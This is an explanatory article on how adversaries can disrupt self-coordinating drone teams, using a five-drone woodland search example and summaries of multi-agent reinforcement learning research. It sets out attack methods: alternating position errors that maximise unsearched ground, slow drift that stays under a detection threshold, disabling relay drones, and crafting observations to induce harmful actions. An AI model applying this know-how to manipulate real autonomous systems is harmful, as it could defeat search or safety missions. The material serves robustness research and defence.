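# Adversarial manipulation of autonomous drone teams through observations, communication and outcome feedback

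## What does a drone team that coordinates itself depend on?

A drone team is a group of uncrewed aircraft that share a task, such as searching a valley for a lost walker, and in which each aircraft uses the information it holds on board to choose its own actions, rather than having a ground station assign them. Engineers build teams this way because a central planner is a single point of failure and needs a good radio link to every aircraft at all times. The drawback is that no aircraft has all the information. The team stays coordinated only while each drone's observations, the messages it receives and what it learns from past results remain compatible with those of the others.

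An opponent can attack that compatibility without attacking the aircraft themselves. Most of the terms used in research on such attacks come from machine learning. An *agent* is a decision-maker, here usually one drone, and its *policy* is the rule that turns its information into an action.

### One decision cycle

A drone in a team repeats the same loop throughout its flight. Its instruments deliver an *observation*, which covers only part of the true situation. The drone combines this with earlier information into a belief, a stored estimate of where things are. It exchanges *messages* with teammates. Its policy picks an action, and the drone carries it out. The result, such as a person found, a near miss or an empty field, can change how the drone, or the next version of its software, acts later.

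In *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), small quadrotors, up to four in simulation and two outdoors, hunt a moving target among obstacles. Ten times a second, each pursuer uses LiDAR, a laser instrument, to measure distances all around it, and reduces the scan to a grid of 120 by 6 cells in which higher numbers mean closer obstacles. It also receives each teammate's position and velocity by radio and predicts their paths by extending their motion a short way ahead in a straight line. These paths go into a second grid of the same shape, where the target's predicted path attracts the pursuer and its teammates' predicted paths repel it. A neural network turns the two grids and the drone's own speed and orientation into a velocity command. The whole process takes about 4 of the 100 milliseconds available.

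When no pursuer can see the target, each drone feeds its own last prediction back in as if it were a sighting, so it can keep predicting the target's position for a while without new evidence. Much of a drone's other information comes from other aircraft. The pursuers pool their sightings, and in the outdoor flights the target's position came from estimates that the aircraft shared, because Li and colleagues wanted to test the policy without the errors of an onboard detector.

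These pursuers learned their policy from results in a simulator that ran 1,024 arenas in parallel, and they do not learn while they fly. Other teams use results during the mission. *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame, 2026) simulates a search team in which each drone keeps its own map of where a missing person may be, lowers its estimate for a place after finding no one there, and shares the observation. *Outcome feedback*, the signal agents receive about how well past actions worked, may therefore take effect within seconds or only after retraining.

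### Five drones, five strips

Suppose five drones have to search a stretch of woodland 500 m wide and 3 km long, divided lengthwise into five strips, each 100 m wide. Drone 1 takes strip 1, drone 2 takes strip 2, and so on. Each drone broadcasts its position. When a drone's battery runs low, it reports this and leaves, and the neighbour nearer to where it stopped takes over the rest of its strip.

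The performance figures come from Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame. A drone at 80 m altitude sees a patch of ground 30 m across, flies at 50 km/h and has 1,800 seconds of battery. Because of the trees, it notices a person it flies over only about 40 per cent of the time, so each strip takes four passes, 12 km in all, or a little over 14 minutes. A healthy drone can just search two strips on one battery, with about 70 seconds left for turns and the flight home. The team has enough battery for a handover, but hardly enough for two drones to search the same strip by mistake.

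Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame use a simple search in even strips as a baseline. Their own method, in which each drone heads for places where lost people tend to turn up, found the person sooner in every configuration. It also needs teammates' positions, because it lowers the value of places within 300 m of another drone so that the drones spread out.

*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) models underwater vehicles that each search an equal share of an area. If batteries are unlimited and no vehicle is lost, they cover the whole area. In one illustrated case with threats, coverage drops to 66 per cent, and communication between the vehicles improves total coverage significantly.

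### The formal model

The standard description of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a list of components, which the five-drone search fills in like this:

| Component | Meaning | In the search |
|---|---|---|
| I | the agents | the five drones |
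| S | the possible true states | where the person is, where each drone is, how full each battery is |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i | fly a pass, take over a strip, go home |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the state and all agents' actions | wind, battery drain |
| Oᵢ | the observations agent i can receive | position fix, camera result, incoming messages |
| O | the probability of those observations, given the actions and the new state | a 40 per cent chance that the camera picks out the person |
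| R | the reward, the same for all agents | 1 when any drone finds the person, otherwise 0 |
| H | the horizon, the number of steps until the end | the battery life |
| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | makes an early find worth more |

At each step all agents act at once. Their actions together form the joint action, the state changes, each agent receives its own observation, and the whole team receives one reward. The team's aim is the highest expected discounted return,

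J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.99, a find 100 steps from now counts for 0.37 of a find now.

The true state is hidden, so agent i's policy πᵢ works from a history hᵢ, the record of that agent's own actions and observations so far. The joint policy π is the set of these policies, one per drone. Its value at a joint history h, meaning all the individual histories together, is the return that the team can expect from there on:

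V^π(h) = Σₛ P(s | h) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Σₒ P(o | a, s′) V^π(h, a, o) ], with a = π(h).

The value of the current histories is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the histories that come next, averaged over the states consistent with the current ones.

The reward depends on the true state and on every drone's action, but drone 3's action depends only on h₃. If h₃ does not fit the true state or the other drones' histories, drone 3 can pick the action that looks best given h₃ and still lower the team's return.

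The model treats messages as extra actions for the sender and extra observations for the receiver. Amato notes that if messages were instant and noiseless and carried no penalty, the agents could do no better than share all their observations at every step. The team would then amount to a single decision-maker controlling all five drones. Drone radio does not meet these conditions. Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame assume that their drones are always in contact, but call this assumption unrealistic in large or obstructed areas.

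Without perfect communication, finding the best joint policy is infeasible for all but tiny problems. Amato calculates that for four agents with four actions, five observations and a history of ten steps, the number of possible joint policies has more than 23 million digits. Real teams therefore use policies that are good but not necessarily the best, which are either learned through training or designed by engineers.

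### Trained policies and written rules

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents by trial and error to earn reward together. The agents start with poor policies and act repeatedly in a simulator, while a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high returns more likely. Most projects use *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, the algorithm may use the true state and every agent's observations and actions. Often this information goes into a critic, a second network that estimates value and steers the updates of each drone's policy. In flight, the critic is not used, and each drone has only its own history. Li and colleagues trained their pursuers this way.

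*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness that such training leaves. The agents' strategies come to rely on one another, and when coordination partly fails, the agents face patterns of interaction they rarely met in training. Their performance can then drop steeply.

Trained drones also often run copies of one shared network, which learns from the experience of all of them. They still behave differently in the air because their histories differ. Sharing a network saves a lot of training, but it may also make teams less robust. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments on trained teams, including quadrotor swarms, and finds that sharing is one of several common practices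 that can hurt performance under disturbance. Part of the reason may be that identical networks make identical mistakes.

Many teams use no learning. In *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023) flew 100 drones within a circle of 125 m radius using a designed traffic algorithm. Other teams divide up tasks by auction, where each drone bids according to its own view of the situation and the highest bid wins.

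*Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to control a drone team. Fixed rules need little computation and work for large teams, but they usually have to be retuned for each scenario. Methods that optimise a plan in flight account for vehicle limits and safety constraints, but they need more computation and require neighbouring drones to exchange planned paths. Trained policies respond in milliseconds, but most handle only one task. Zhou and colleagues trained a policy for several tasks and tested it in simulated flights through obstacles with 10 to 100 drones. It succeeded in 96 to 100 per cent of runs, while one rule-based method fell below 10 per cent where obstacles were dense.

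The choice between rules and networks matters less for manipulation than these figures suggest, because both work on the same inputs. A team also depends on its inputs when its drones exchange no messages. In *CrazyMARL* (2025), two quadrotors with identical policies carry a hanging load together without communicating. Each still needs the positions of the other quadrotor and the load, which an external motion-capture system provides.

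### How correct drones make a failing team

A drone team receives three kinds of information from outside: observations through its sensors, messages through its radio, and outcomes through whatever records how well past actions worked. An error in any of them can make the team fail even if every drone acts correctly on the information it has.

Suppose that drone 3 starts late with a weak battery, breaks off after a few hundred metres and announces this. Its neighbours, drones 2 and 4, are both ahead of it and flying away. Drone 2 is 400 m from the point where drone 3 stopped and drone 4 is 500 m from it, so drone 2 should take over. But the last position drone 2 has received from drone 4 is 15 seconds old. Drone 4 has flown about 200 m since then, so drone 2's map still shows it about 300 m from that point. Following the rule, drone 2 leaves the strip to drone 4 and carries on. Drone 4 has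 up-to-date information, so it leaves the strip to drone 2 and also carries on. Both drones have applied the rule correctly, but neither searches the rest of strip 3.

The gap then distorts the team's estimate of where the person is. Each neighbour's records assign strip 3 to the other, so when the sweep ends without a find, the drones count all five strips as searched once. If the person was equally likely to be in any strip at the start, the drones' maps still show 20 per cent for each. But the search had a 40 per cent chance of finding a person in any of the other four strips, and almost no chance in strip 3. By Bayes' rule, the probability for strip 3 is now 0.2 / (0.2 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.6), or about 29 per cent, against 18 per cent for each of the others. The team plans its second round from maps that don't show strip 3 as the most likely location.

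If the neighbours had been flying towards the spot, a similar delay could have sent both of them into strip 3, leaving two aircraft close together and no spare battery. The survey *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how agents with limited communication compute optimal assignments from different information, so the assignments conflict. The team has then lost what Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, call *coordination integrity*, the state in which the agents' beliefs, messages and commitments remain compatible.

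Engineers have remedies for this problem when nobody is causing it deliberately. The drones can exchange data until they agree on the situation and only then divide the work, though the survey warns that this takes considerable time and often a lot of data. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (Horaira, 2026) describes another method, for drones that have to fill the places of a formation. Messages such as "I take this place" and "I release it" fail when one gets lost or the sender crashes halfway. So each drone keeps renewing its claim, and a claim that nobody renews fades from the other drones' tables until the place counts as free. In simulations at normal difficulty, the team restored its formation in 96 to 100 per cent of runs after half its drones failed without notice. Such a rule would eventually have reopened strip 3, since neither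 neighbour was renewing a claim to it. But it treats a working drone whose signal does not get through the same way as one that has crashed.

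## How does a strategic adversary differ from noise and broken parts?

In the woodland search, most of strip 3 went unsearched because one position report was 15 seconds old when two drones had to settle a handover. On most flights a delay like that does no harm, because no handover is due. An opponent who could delay one report would wait until a handover was due, and could then cause the same failure on purpose, with the same drones, the same rule and the same length of delay.

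### Four kinds of disturbance

*Benign noise* is random error that does not depend on what would hurt the team. Position fixes wander by a few metres, cameras miss people under trees, and radio packets get lost. Li and colleagues, who tested trained teams under disturbance, attribute such noise to heat in the electronics, inaccurate sensors and the surroundings.

A *component fault* is an unintentional failure of a part or a whole drone. For example, a motor seizes, a battery gives out, or the onboard computer runs short of processing time and the drone starts to act at random. Faults tend to persist, and many are obvious because the drone stops transmitting or comes down. Faults in different drones are usually independent unless they share a cause, such as a bad software update installed on every drone.

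A *Byzantine agent* is a team member that may behave in any way, including sending different lies to different teammates. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. They showed that with spoken messages, the problem can be solved only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. A team of five could cope with one traitor but not with two. The practical problem behind the story was computers with malfunctioning components, but designers who assume Byzantine agents prepare for the worst possible behaviour, whatever its cause.

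A *strategic adversary* is an opponent who chooses what to disturb, when and in which direction, in order to harm the team. If the adversary controls a member, a *compromised drone*, the team contains a deliberate Byzantine agent. But the adversary may control no drone and instead manipulate from outside what honest drones sense and hear. The two-thirds rule is little help in that case. If a false signal shifts the position fixes of all five searchers, they will all honestly report wrong positions.

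| | Source | Correlation between drones | Timing | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign noise | sensors, radio, weather | none, or unrelated to the team's weak points | unrelated to the mission | engineers can measure its usual size in advance |
| Component fault | wear, defects, accidents | usually none, unless drones share a cause | random, then often lasting | often obvious |
| Byzantine agent | any, within the team | any, including collusion | any | may look healthy to some teammates and broken to others |
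| Strategic adversary | an opponent inside or outside the team | whatever does most damage | whatever does most damage | as low as the opponent's aim allows |

The drones observe only effects, so they often cannot tell which row of the table applies. A silent drone may have a flat battery or a jammed radio. In either case, another drone must first take over its strip. But an opponent who silenced one drone may also be able to silence its replacement, whereas a flat battery affects only one drone.

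The difference also has a mathematical form. Write J(π, u) for the return that a team with joint policy π achieves under a disturbance u. If the disturbance is noise, the team's prospects depend on the average of J over all the values that u may take. If an adversary picks u from the same set U, they depend on the minimum:

min over u in U of J(π, u) ≤ average over u in U of J(π, u).

An adversary that chooses the most harmful perturbation from a set does at least as much harm as noise drawn from the same set, because the team's minimum performance over the set cannot exceed its average. The *perturbation budget* defines the set by limiting how much, how often or on how many agents the adversary may alter information.

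Research models often give the adversary only some of these choices. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) studies small aircraft that keep their distance by broadcasting their satellite positions to one another. It models the corruption of these positions as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. The adversary chooses the direction of the error, changing the traffic picture in the way that most reduces each aircraft's safety, but it cannot choose when to do so because the changes occur at random with a fixed probability.

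### Imani and Lan's argument

Imani and Lan argue that the usual safeguards do not prepare a drone team for the kind of failure a strategic adversary causes. In their account, conventional distributed autonomy rests on the assumption that uncertainty is undirected and only weakly correlated between drones. Errors then tend to average out, and spare aircraft and replanning handle the rest. Parts fail separately, the mission gets worse gradually, and engineers can find the fault. Under these assumptions, it makes sense to test each drone by itself for stability and fault tolerance.

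Assumptions that suit noise and broken parts no longer hold under attack. Observations, messages and outcomes may all be misleading, although each looks plausible to the drone that receives it. The adversary's influence builds up over successive decisions, and the adversary times it for when the team is replanning, handing over tasks or keeping aircraft apart. Learning normally corrects errors, but learning from biased evidence can make them worse. Decentralisation still provides spare capacity, but it also makes the team depend on its drones having matching beliefs and commitments.

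Imani and Lan describe the failure as a loss of coordination integrity. They divide this into the consistency of the drones' beliefs, the credibility of the information they exchange, and the stability of their commitments when they divide tasks, avoid each other and time their actions. In the woodland search, the drones' beliefs became inconsistent first and their commitments failed as a result, although they had sent only true messages. Imani and Lan therefore want engineers to check conditions that apply to the whole team. For the search, one condition might be that each strip always has exactly one drone responsible for it.

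Their boldest claim is that small influences well aligned with how the team makes decisions can cause an abrupt breakdown with no visible fault in any component. One reason they give is that a slight difference in belief near a decision boundary can produce a completely different action.

The handover rule has such a boundary. Drone 2 is 400 m from the place where drone 3 stopped, and drone 4 is 500 m from it. Suppose drone 2's map overstates its own distance from that place and understates drone 4's by the same amount. If each error is 49 m, drone 2 still appears nearer, so the errors make no difference. If each error is 51 m, drone 2 leaves the strip to drone 4. Drone 4 has the true positions, so it leaves the strip to drone 2, and no drone searches it. If drone 4 had the same false map, it would take over the strip, and the team would lose only 100 m of flying.

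A small change in error can have a large effect on one decision. Random error can also cross decision boundaries, but less reliably. Experiments are needed to determine whether many small disturbances add up until a whole team collapses. Imani and Lan report no experiments, simulations or proofs, and they don't quantify "small" or "abrupt". Their four-page position paper came from *Advances in AI-Enabled Tactical Autonomy*, a symposium that Howard University and the US Air Force Research Laboratory organised in April 2026.

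The contrast also describes how engineers build and test such systems better than it describes what researchers study. Imani and Lan cite work on attacks against learning agents from as early as 2017. They add an emphasis on the team rather than the single agent, and they expect the adversary to use AI too, to watch the team, probe its reactions and adapt to its defences. If they are right about how the adversary will use AI, a test against a fixed list of attacks will go out of date.

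Some arithmetic helps to judge how much an adversary gains from being able to choose.

### Sixty metres to the left or right

The wood is 500 m wide, and each strip is 100 m wide. Suppose every drone in the search has a position error of 60 m across the strips, so it flies its passes 60 m too far left or right while its instruments show it on course.

If all five errors point to the right, the team searches from 60 m to 560 m. It misses the first 60 m of the wood, or 12 per cent, and wastes effort searching 60 m beyond the far edge.

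If each error points left or right at random, independently of the others, the drones leave some gaps and overlap in other places. Across 380 m of the wood's width, two drones could cover each spot, each with a probability of one half, so the team misses it a quarter of the time. In the remaining 120 m, near the two edges, only one drone could cover each spot, so the team misses it half the time. On average the team misses 380/4 + 120/2 = 155 m, or 31 per cent of the width.

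An adversary would choose alternating directions. With drones 1, 3 and 5 too far right and drones 2 and 4 too far left, the team searches from 40 to 160 m, from 240 to 360 m and from 460 to 500 m. That leaves 220 m, or 44 per cent, unsearched, and no other combination of left and right leaves more.

A second sweep widens the difference. Errors from noise point in new directions each time, so the second sweep closes most of the gaps, whereas an adversary can repeat the same errors and leave the same gaps open. The last column below assumes that the person is equally likely to be anywhere in the wood and that each look has an independent 40 per cent chance of success.

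| Errors of 60 m | Missed after one sweep | Missed after two sweeps | Chance of a find within two sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 64% |
| All the same way, both times | 12% | 12% | 56% |
| Random, new each time | 31% | 11% | 54% |
| Alternating, both times | 44% | 44% | 43% |

The chance of a find falls less steeply than the coverage, because ground that two drones search by mistake is searched more thoroughly. Alternating errors also put drones 1 and 2 only 20 m apart sideways, on the wrong sides of each other, while both maps show a gap of 100 m.

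Every drone is equally wrong in the last three rows. In the first sweep, errors do the least harm when they all agree, because the drones remain consistent with one another. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases an attack on this. Its example uses a test based on the battle game StarCraft, in which agents win by jointly shooting at the weakest enemy. If altered observations make different enemies look weakest to different agents, the agents split their fire. The attack therefore tries to make the agents disagree, a strategy the paper compares to divide and conquer. It applies even if the agents' observations hardly overlap, because the agents still need matching beliefs.

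In the woodland search, the adversary must therefore be able to give neighbouring drones different errors. An adversary who can only shift them all in the same way is limited to the 12 per cent.

### Choosing a direction among many inputs

A single drone's decision offers the adversary a similar choice. A policy turns many input numbers, such as distances to obstacles in different directions, into a score for each action. In the simplest case the score is linear,

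f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

where d is the number of inputs and the weights w show how much each one counts. A disturbance r, a small change to every input, changes the score by

w · r = |w| |r| cos θ,

where |r| is the length of the disturbance and θ is the angle between r and w. An adversary who knows the weights changes each input in proportion to its weight. Then cos θ = 1 and all the small changes add up. In a random direction they mostly cancel. The squares of the d components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in a random direction each averages 1/d, and a typical value of cos θ is 1/√d.

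A chosen disturbance therefore has about √d times the effect of a random one of equal length. For 96 inputs the factor is about 9.8. The pursuing quadrotors described earlier feed a laser grid of 120 by 6 cells, or 720 inputs, into their network. If their policy were linear, the factor would be about 27.

Noise varies from one moment to the next, however, and occasionally points in a harmful direction by chance. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) accounts for this in a theorem about linear classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two classes by the sign of such a score. For random noise to change the decision one time in 20, it must be at least 3.6 times as large as the smallest chosen disturbance that changes it, according to the theorem's lower bound for 96 inputs. This gap is still considerable, but well below 9.8.

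Neural networks are not linear, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to classifiers with curved decision boundaries, provided that the curvature is small. This condition is strict, because for a single random direction and 96 inputs, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 480 times the distance from the input to the boundary. The estimates were nevertheless very accurate in their experiments on image classifiers that were state of the art at the time. That accuracy cannot be assumed for a drone's policy without measuring it, so the factor of √d is a guide to the order of magnitude.

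An adversary can rarely alter every input. Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search for the worst disturbance only within m randomly chosen directions out of d. This attacker needs a disturbance about √(d/m) times as large as an unrestricted attacker does. With 6 directions out of 96, the disturbance must be about 4 times as large, compared with 9.8 times for noise. The theorem bounds this factor only loosely when there are so few directions, and real attackers control particular sensors rather than random directions. Still, the result suggests that an adversary with limited access keeps much of its advantage over noise.

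### Staying below the alarm

A drone's software might flag any change in position between two updates that differs from the expected motion by more than 3 m. This check would catch a sudden jump of 60 m, but it would miss an error that grows by 0.5 m per update and reaches 60 m after 120 updates.

At one update per second, this takes two minutes, during which the drone flies about 1.7 km, a little over half of its first pass. Its track bends by about two degrees, which a light crosswind could also cause. If the 120 steps of 0.5 m had gone left and right at random, they would typically have added up to about 5.5 m, because the total of random steps tends to grow only with the square root of their number.

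This caution slows the attack, since the drones still cover most of the right ground until the error has built up. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) includes this trade-off in its threat model. Robots report their locations to a route planner, and some of the robots are adversarial. These "monitor-aware" adversaries know that a large discrepancy is stronger evidence of manipulation, so they keep each false report close to the truth. They coordinate their reports with one another to retain their influence over the routes. The paper uses these adversaries to stress-test its own defence.

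Noise does not adjust itself to stay below a detection threshold, and a broken sensor often produces values that any check would reject. A threshold set from past noise and faults may miss an adversary who knows roughly where it is and shifts the measured position slowly enough to stay below it. Comparing the position with a second source, or over a longer period, can still reveal the drift.

### Three relay drones

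In a larger team, some drones may relay messages between groups too far apart to communicate directly. For example, three relays might connect the two halves of a team of 20, with any one of them enough to keep the connection. If each relay fails independently with a probability of 0.05 per mission, the probability that all three fail in the same mission is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or once in 8,000 missions, which most operators would accept.

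In a team of 20 drones with three relays, an adversary who can disable three drones will pick the relays. Random faults rarely disable three drones at once, and even if exactly three failed at random, the chance that they would be the three relays is 1 in 1,140.

Faults are not always independent, either. If a shared cause such as icing stopped all three relays in one mission out of 100, the estimate of one in 8,000 would be far too low even without an adversary. Engineers who already look for common causes of failure will find some of the likely targets, because an adversary can exploit the same causes. They will miss others, since three relays from different makers with separate batteries have little in common except their importance to the team, and an adversary may attack all three for that reason.

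In training, as in testing, random faults seldom hit the combination that matters. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* instead sets up a game that adds two players to the team's agents, a Switcher that selects when to induce faults and an Adversary. The method looks for the team policy that performs best against the most damaging selection, so it again optimizes for the worst case instead of the average.

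### Noise and attacks on trained teams

These calculations use fixed rules and simple formulas. Li and colleagues tested trained policies under both noise and attacks, in 82,620 experiments (18 tasks × 34 training configurations × 5 repetitions × 27 tests). In six of the tasks, quadrotor swarms hold formations, swap places among obstacles or fly through an oncoming group. The other tasks involve robot hands, traffic control and the voltage in power grids.

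The tests measure two things that, as Li and colleagues point out, researchers often confuse. *Robustness* is performing well during a disturbance, and *resilience* is recovering after it:

- Robustness(π) = average over u of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], while the disturbance u continues;
- Resilience(π) = average over u of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from the state in which u has left the team, with no further disturbance.

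A team can be resilient, meaning that it recovers after a disturbance, without being robust while the disturbance lasts, and vice versa. In one case, two quadrotors flew to separate goals while an attack slightly falsified both drones' observations. They got close but could not hold their positions precisely. When the attack stopped, they reached their goals easily. In another, two quadrotors coped with more and larger obstacles than usual, apart from minor collisions. But when they restarted from a disturbed state very near the goal, they accelerated too hard, overshot it and struggled to settle. They had rarely started that close in training. Resilience is more useful against a gust of wind, which passes, than against an opponent, who can keep attacking throughout the mission.

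Li and colleagues used 13 kinds of disturbance. Six alter what agents observe, six alter what they do, and one changes the environment, such as the size of the obstacles. The mildest disturbance to observations is Gaussian noise, which is random error with a bell-shaped distribution. A greedy attack uses the policy's internals to find, at each moment, the false observation that most changes the agent's choice of action. This makes it a *white-box* attack, unlike a *black-box* attack, which works without knowledge of the internals. A learned attack comes from a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning to do as much damage as possible over the whole task. Each of the three affects either all agents, with a budget of 0.1, or a single agent, with a budget of 0.2. The 13 kinds do not include false messages or false outcomes.

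Robustness to one kind of disturbance did not carry over well to another. A team that withstood altered actions could still fail when its observations were wrong. Robustness to disturbances of all agents also did not carry over to disturbances of one. Li and colleagues think this explains why, in earlier work, agents trained with a method called M3DDPG could handle small disturbances of the whole team but failed when a single member suffered a large one.

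The paper calls these cases "uncorrelated", but its statistics support a weaker claim. Results correlate significantly less between the three groups (observations, actions and environment) than within them, which does not show that the correlation between groups is zero. The evidence for the difference between one agent and all agents is weaker, though still significant at the 5 per cent level.

The same comparison suggests that noise and attacks are less distinct than their definitions imply. The six disturbances of observations include Gaussian noise as well as greedy and learned attacks, and results within this group were relatively closely correlated. The same holds for the six disturbances of actions. A team's robustness to noise therefore seems to predict, to some extent, its robustness to an attack of the same kind. The extent is unclear because the statistical tests compare observations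 with actions and one agent with all agents, but not noise with attacks. The correlations also show only which teams do better than others, so even the team that copes best with both noise and an attack may still crash.

The severity of a disturbance seems to matter a lot. When a disturbance did little damage, the teams that cooperated best under normal conditions were also the most robust, so ordinary training for better teamwork helped. This link weakened as the damage increased, with a similar trend for random disturbances, greedy attacks and learned attacks. Li and colleagues recommend dedicated defences only for large disturbances. But an adversary can cause a large disturbance with a small budget, as with the alternating errors in the woodland search, so engineers cannot tell from the budget alone how large the disturbance will be.

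## How can false observations break up a team?

In the woodland search, alternating position errors of 60 m left 44 per cent of the wood unsearched, although the attack did not alter the trees, the lost walker or the aircraft. Most research on false observations is on attacks of this kind, in which the adversary changes only what the agents see.

### The state-adversarial model

The usual formal description comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, who developed it for a single agent. At each step the world is in a true state s. The adversary replaces the agent's view of it with a false one, ν(s), and the agent chooses its action a from that:

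a ~ π( · | ν(s) ), with ν(s) in B(s).

The next state then depends on the true state s. B(s) is the perturbation budget, the set of false views the adversary may present when the true state is s, such as all positions within 60 m of the real one. Without this limit the problem would be trivial, because the adversary could make the agent's observations worthless. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong satellite position and hits a wall.

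A Dec-POMDP also allows for imperfect observations, but with fixed probabilities. The camera in the search misses a person 60 per cent of the time, whatever policy the drone uses, whereas an adversary fits the error to the policy. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) extended the model to teams and proved that if the adversary's rule for choosing false views is fixed, the problem becomes a Dec-POMDP again. If the fixed rule also gives every true state its own false view, the agents can learn to translate back and lose nothing. For example, a constant error of 60 m to the right would do little harm to a team that had trained with it.

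In the team version, each agent has its own adversary with access to the true state, so two agents can receive different false views of the same situation. Han and colleagues give the example of agents that must together cover a set of landmarks. Misled by false views, the agents head the wrong way and leave one landmark uncovered, much as drones 2 and 4 left strip 3 uncovered. *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks* (2023) adapts the model to agents that see only part of the state and to an adversary that can attack only some of them.

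There is normally a policy that is best in every state, but Zhang and colleagues show that there may be none when defending against the strongest adversary in this model, because a policy that does better in one state does worse in another. In their three-state example, the policy that is best with true observations gets no reward when the adversary makes one state look like another, while a policy that acts at random still gets some. Han and colleagues found the same for teams, but proved that if the numbers of states and actions are finite, there is always a policy that achieves the highest worst-case return on average over the starting states.

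Zhang and colleagues also show that the loss is at most a constant times the largest change that a permitted false observation can cause in the agent's action probabilities. With a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is nearly 20,000 times the largest possible reward, so the bound guarantees little in practice. It does suggest training the agent to act almost the same on neighbouring observations.

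### Altering, hiding and delaying

Altering an observation means replacing a value with a wrong one, such as a position that is off by 60 m. The model was made for this case, and most of the experiments below use it.

Hiding means removing something from a drone's view, such as a teammate 20 m away. This changes the observation from "obstacle at 20 m" to "nothing there", which is too large a change for an attacker who can alter each number only slightly. A drone that remembers where its teammate was a second ago may also notice a missing teammate more easily than a misplaced one.

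Delaying an observation means delivering a true value late. Late values were once correct, and successive ones fit together as real motion, so they can pass checks that would catch an invented position. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rainbow Delay Compensation* that the parts of an agent's view usually differ in age. A drone knows its own speed immediately, while its information about one teammate may be one step old and about another three steps old. To describe this, they extend the state to include the last few states.

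Fu and colleagues delayed observations at random, and teams trained under these delays with an ordinary learning algorithm won almost no games in two of three StarCraft tasks. Adding a network that reconstructs the current view from past observations and actions, and changing the training, brought results close to those without delay in some settings. This remedy requires the agent to know how old each part of its view is, and an adversary who can also falsify the time stamps could prevent that.

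Late observations also limit a team in the same way as delayed actions. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this equivalence, known for single agents, also holds for cooperative teams whose policies use their full histories, contrary to an assumption by Fu and colleagues. A team that sees everything two steps late has the same best possible performance as one that sees immediately but acts two steps late, although one may learn much more easily than the other.

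### From a wrong action to a harmful one

An attack on a team has to do more than change the drones' actions. Suppose a false reading makes drone 1 fly the four passes over its strip in reverse order. Nearly all of its actions change, but it still searches the whole strip.

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to study this for cooperative teams, by their own account. They used a StarCraft battle of five trained agents against five opponents and attacked one agent. A simple attack, which did not aim for any particular action, left the team winning 28.7 per cent of its games. That was less harmful than making the agent act at random. Lin and colleagues then controlled the agent directly to find out which behaviour does most damage:

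| How the attacked agent chooses its actions | Average team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| its own policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| at random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| always the action its own network rates lowest | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| a policy trained to minimise the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |

An agent that always took its lowest-rated action walked out of the opponents' sight and stayed there, so it survived while its team lost. The trained saboteur hid until its team was almost beaten and then walked into the enemy, sometimes luring teammates along.

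The attack on observations targets one agent in a team of five and has two steps. First, the adversary treats the other four agents as part of the environment and trains a policy to pick the most harmful action for the target, which needs only black-box access. Second, the adversary uses the internals of the target's network to alter its observation so that the network, itself unchanged, chooses that action. The team's win rate fell from 98.9 per cent to 0, and its reward fell almost as far as when the adversary controlled the agent directly. The agent's observation consisted of 96 numbers between −1 and 1, and the changes to them added up to 8.3 on average.

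The most harmful action is useless to the adversary if no permitted observation induces it. When Lin and colleagues altered the observations in small, fixed increments, the team won 83 per cent of games when the attack targeted the saboteur's actions and 2 per cent when it targeted the lowest-rated actions. They therefore added a penalty to the attack's first step to favour harmful actions that are also easy to induce, and let the increments grow when an attempt failed.

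The sides in this battle were even, so a team that lost one agent's help was nearly certain to lose, whatever that agent did instead. The gap between the effects of random and chosen actions should be wider in a team with capacity to spare. Attacks have also improved since this 2020 result. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested an attack that links its alterations over time, on the same map and again with one victim. The attack reduced the team's reward further than several earlier methods, including one designed for attacking cooperative teams.

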